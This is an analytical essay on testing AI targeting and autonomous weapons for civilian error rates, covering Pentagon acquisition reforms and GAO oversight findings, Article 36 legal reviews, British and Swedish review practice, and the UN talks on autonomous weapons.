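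A serious test can fit within a 30-day deadline. Suppose testers want to show that a new model in a targeting tool recommends striking an occupied building in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. They need about 3,000 scenarios without a mistake. If an officer takes half an hour to check each answer, the checking takes 1,500 hours, or about a month for ten officers. The testers would also need to have the scenarios ready before the model came out.

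The work has to be repeated for every release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each vendor released four models a year, the test would take 48,000 hours, the full-time work of almost 30 people, and would cover only one kind of mistake in one tool. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but argue that the department hasn't added the evaluation staff or equipment to match. They also note that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes assurance (checking that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars but doesn't name an office to do it.

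GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines the part of the Pentagon that might be expected to do this work. The department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." By February 2026 it had reported 378 uses of AI, and the ones GAO examined included automatic target recognition. GAO recommended that the chief AI office address its staffing needs and define the roles and meeting schedule of the council where the services discuss problems. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which describes the GAO report, the council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had problems in that period that it could have helped with.

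An empty post doesn't prove that anybody skipped a test. But according to Eisner's (2026) summary of GAO's findings in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials also acknowledged that weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The chain of command is also awkward because it makes one official responsible for checking AI, hurrying it into use, and waiving the rules that slow it down. Since August 2025, the chief AI office has answered to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board and oversees developmental testing.

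### Whose risk falls when weapons arrive sooner

Critics of speed sometimes understate the case for it. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major American programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. A drone planned 12 years ago would be nearly useless now. Troops who wait that long fight with older equipment, and some may die because of it.

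Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to the transcript in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the army buys something that costs too much or falls short of what it asked for. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die in war. He added that an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands is better than an unachievable perfect one that never finishes testing, and promised to remove "excessive testing oversight". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that in a later speech he listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats "as operational risks".

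Independent analysts agree with much of this. Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, call the reforms long overdue and see falling behind as a greater danger than overspending. They also warn that the reforms could go too far by undermining the testing that shows whether new weapons work.

Trading one risk for the other makes most sense when the same people bear both. For a drone, that depends on what the 85% solution lacks:

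| What is missing | Who bears most of the risk | Who is likely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten minutes of battery life | The platoon | The platoon, on the first day |
| A radio link that survives jamming | The platoon | The platoon, at the front |
| The ability to tell a pipe from a rifle | Residents | Perhaps nobody |

Fielding early and improving later works well for the first two faults, because soldiers will complain and the company can send an update. It works badly for the third, because residents have no way to file a fault report and armies often fail to count the civilians they kill. A programme that judges software by how much soldiers use it could even reward a drone that marks too many people, if soldiers think it is finding more fighters.

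Troops don't always gain from speed either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine as error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. It also cites inaccurate AI-generated intelligence behind Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians. Residents can gain if an accurate drone replaces artillery a year sooner. Nobody can tell which case applies without measuring how often the drone is wrong about civilians, and a hurried programme is likely to cut that test.

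Cutting testing also saves little time on a slow programme. Six weeks in the mock town is about 1% of a 12-year programme and would supply about 2,700 civilian sightings. If the system made no mistakes in those sightings and errors didn't cluster, that would be enough to rule out an error rate of about 1 in 900 or higher. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it often gets the blame for delays that began with an unrealistic plan. An army in a hurry would do better to start with a realistic plan and involve testers earlier.

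A six-week delay is a real obstacle for software that changes every month. Instead of holding back a new model entirely, the army could issue it at once for searching empty roads, where a mistake about a resident is less likely, and allow it over towns after the trial. This gives up some military value, but troops would go without the new model only in places where using it before the trial would put residents at risk.

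### Legal weapons reviews

A Pentagon board that waives the department's own rules still can't waive the laws of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, though only a minority are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

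Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that soldiers can't aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. They can look at how widely a rifle's bullets spread at 300 metres, but when a weapon selects its own targets, they depend on testers to find out how often it selects civilians.

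They also need to know where the army will use it, because precision depends on what share of the people there are fighters. If a weapon with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate attacked everyone it marked, nearly all the people it attacked in a trench system full of fighters would be fighters. In a town where one person in 100 is a fighter, about 69% of the people it attacked would be civilians. Article 36 sets no maximum for this percentage, but a lawyer could hardly defend using the weapon in that town. The same test report could therefore support approval for the trenches and a ban on use in towns.

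Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so the description of that use matters as much as the test data. If the army tells them the weapon will fly only over trenches, they may never ask for a trial with residents. A commander who later sends it into a town relies on a review that didn't consider towns. The commander must still obey the law in each attack, but would have no data for judging whether using the weapon there is lawful.

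Software makes it harder to tell when a weapon needs a new review. The Red Cross's guide to these reviews advises states to repeat them after a change to how a weapon works or what it does. Retraining a recognition model may look like a routine update but change which people it marks. Lawyers could make their approval conditional on measured limits, such as a false-positive rate below 0.1% in crowds, and require a new review if a retest exceeds them. Testers would then know which numbers to collect.

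Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 requires a review of decision-support tools. Some argue that a tool that proposes targets is part of a "means or method of warfare" and needs a review, while others regard it as office software. Article 36 also doesn't require states to publish their reviews or let anyone else check them. If the trial behind a review was unrepresentative, the lawyers may have no way of knowing, and outsiders usually can't find out.

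### British and Swedish rules

Britain has joined the protocol, and lawyers in its defence ministry review weapons at several stages of development. Under Britain's 2022 principles for military AI, the ministry should consider effects on people, including civilians, the targets of military action and ministry staff, throughout a system's lifetime. A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into requirements for individual projects.

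On paper, this gives a British tester a better reason than the American manual does to ask that a trial include a crowded market. But the British rules set no maximum error rate and no minimum number of encounters with civilians. Britain also appears to have no direct equivalent of the American testing office, whose director must by law report to Congress. A British project team could therefore discuss civilians at length in its risk assessment and still test the drone over an empty field.

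Sweden has used a committee for weapons reviews since 1974. Its members are experts in law, medicine, military affairs and weapons technology. This mix seems well suited to AI, because an engineer can ask whether the fighters in the trial all stood in the open, a question a lawyer might not think of. But the committee must still rely on trials designed by others, unless it can request new ones in time for them to be run.

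A sensible system would combine Britain's duty to consider civilians, Sweden's mixed expertise, and a testing office that answers to the legislature, as in the United States.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, which may or may not be binding, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a rule all the others want.

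Testing is one of the less controversial subjects in international talks on autonomous weapons. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles under which risk assessment and risk reduction measures should be part of designing, testing and deploying these weapons. A non-binding political declaration launched by the United States in 2023 calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" of military AI throughout its life. Neither text specifies how many civilians, real or simulated, a trial should include, or what error rate is too high.

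The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that rely less on testing. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area, duration and situations of use, such as allowing them only where there are no civilians. A weapon that attacks only warships far from shipping lanes would need fewer trials around civilians than one that attacks fighters in a town. The military would still have to check that the area was free of civilians, both before and during the weapon's use.

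Russia and the United States oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and in late 2025 both voted against a General Assembly resolution on them. India has called a binding agreement premature. Governments that object generally argue that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that national reviews can apply those laws. They add that a broad ban might block weapons that would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. That could be true of some weapons, but to show it, a government would need representative trials of both the weapon and the soldiers, and would have to let someone outside the programme see the results.

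A treaty duty to test "in realistic conditions" would also leave a gap, because a government could meet it by testing in an empty desert and declaring that it expects to fight there. The rule would protect people in towns only if it also barred the army from using the weapon in conditions that the trials hadn't covered.
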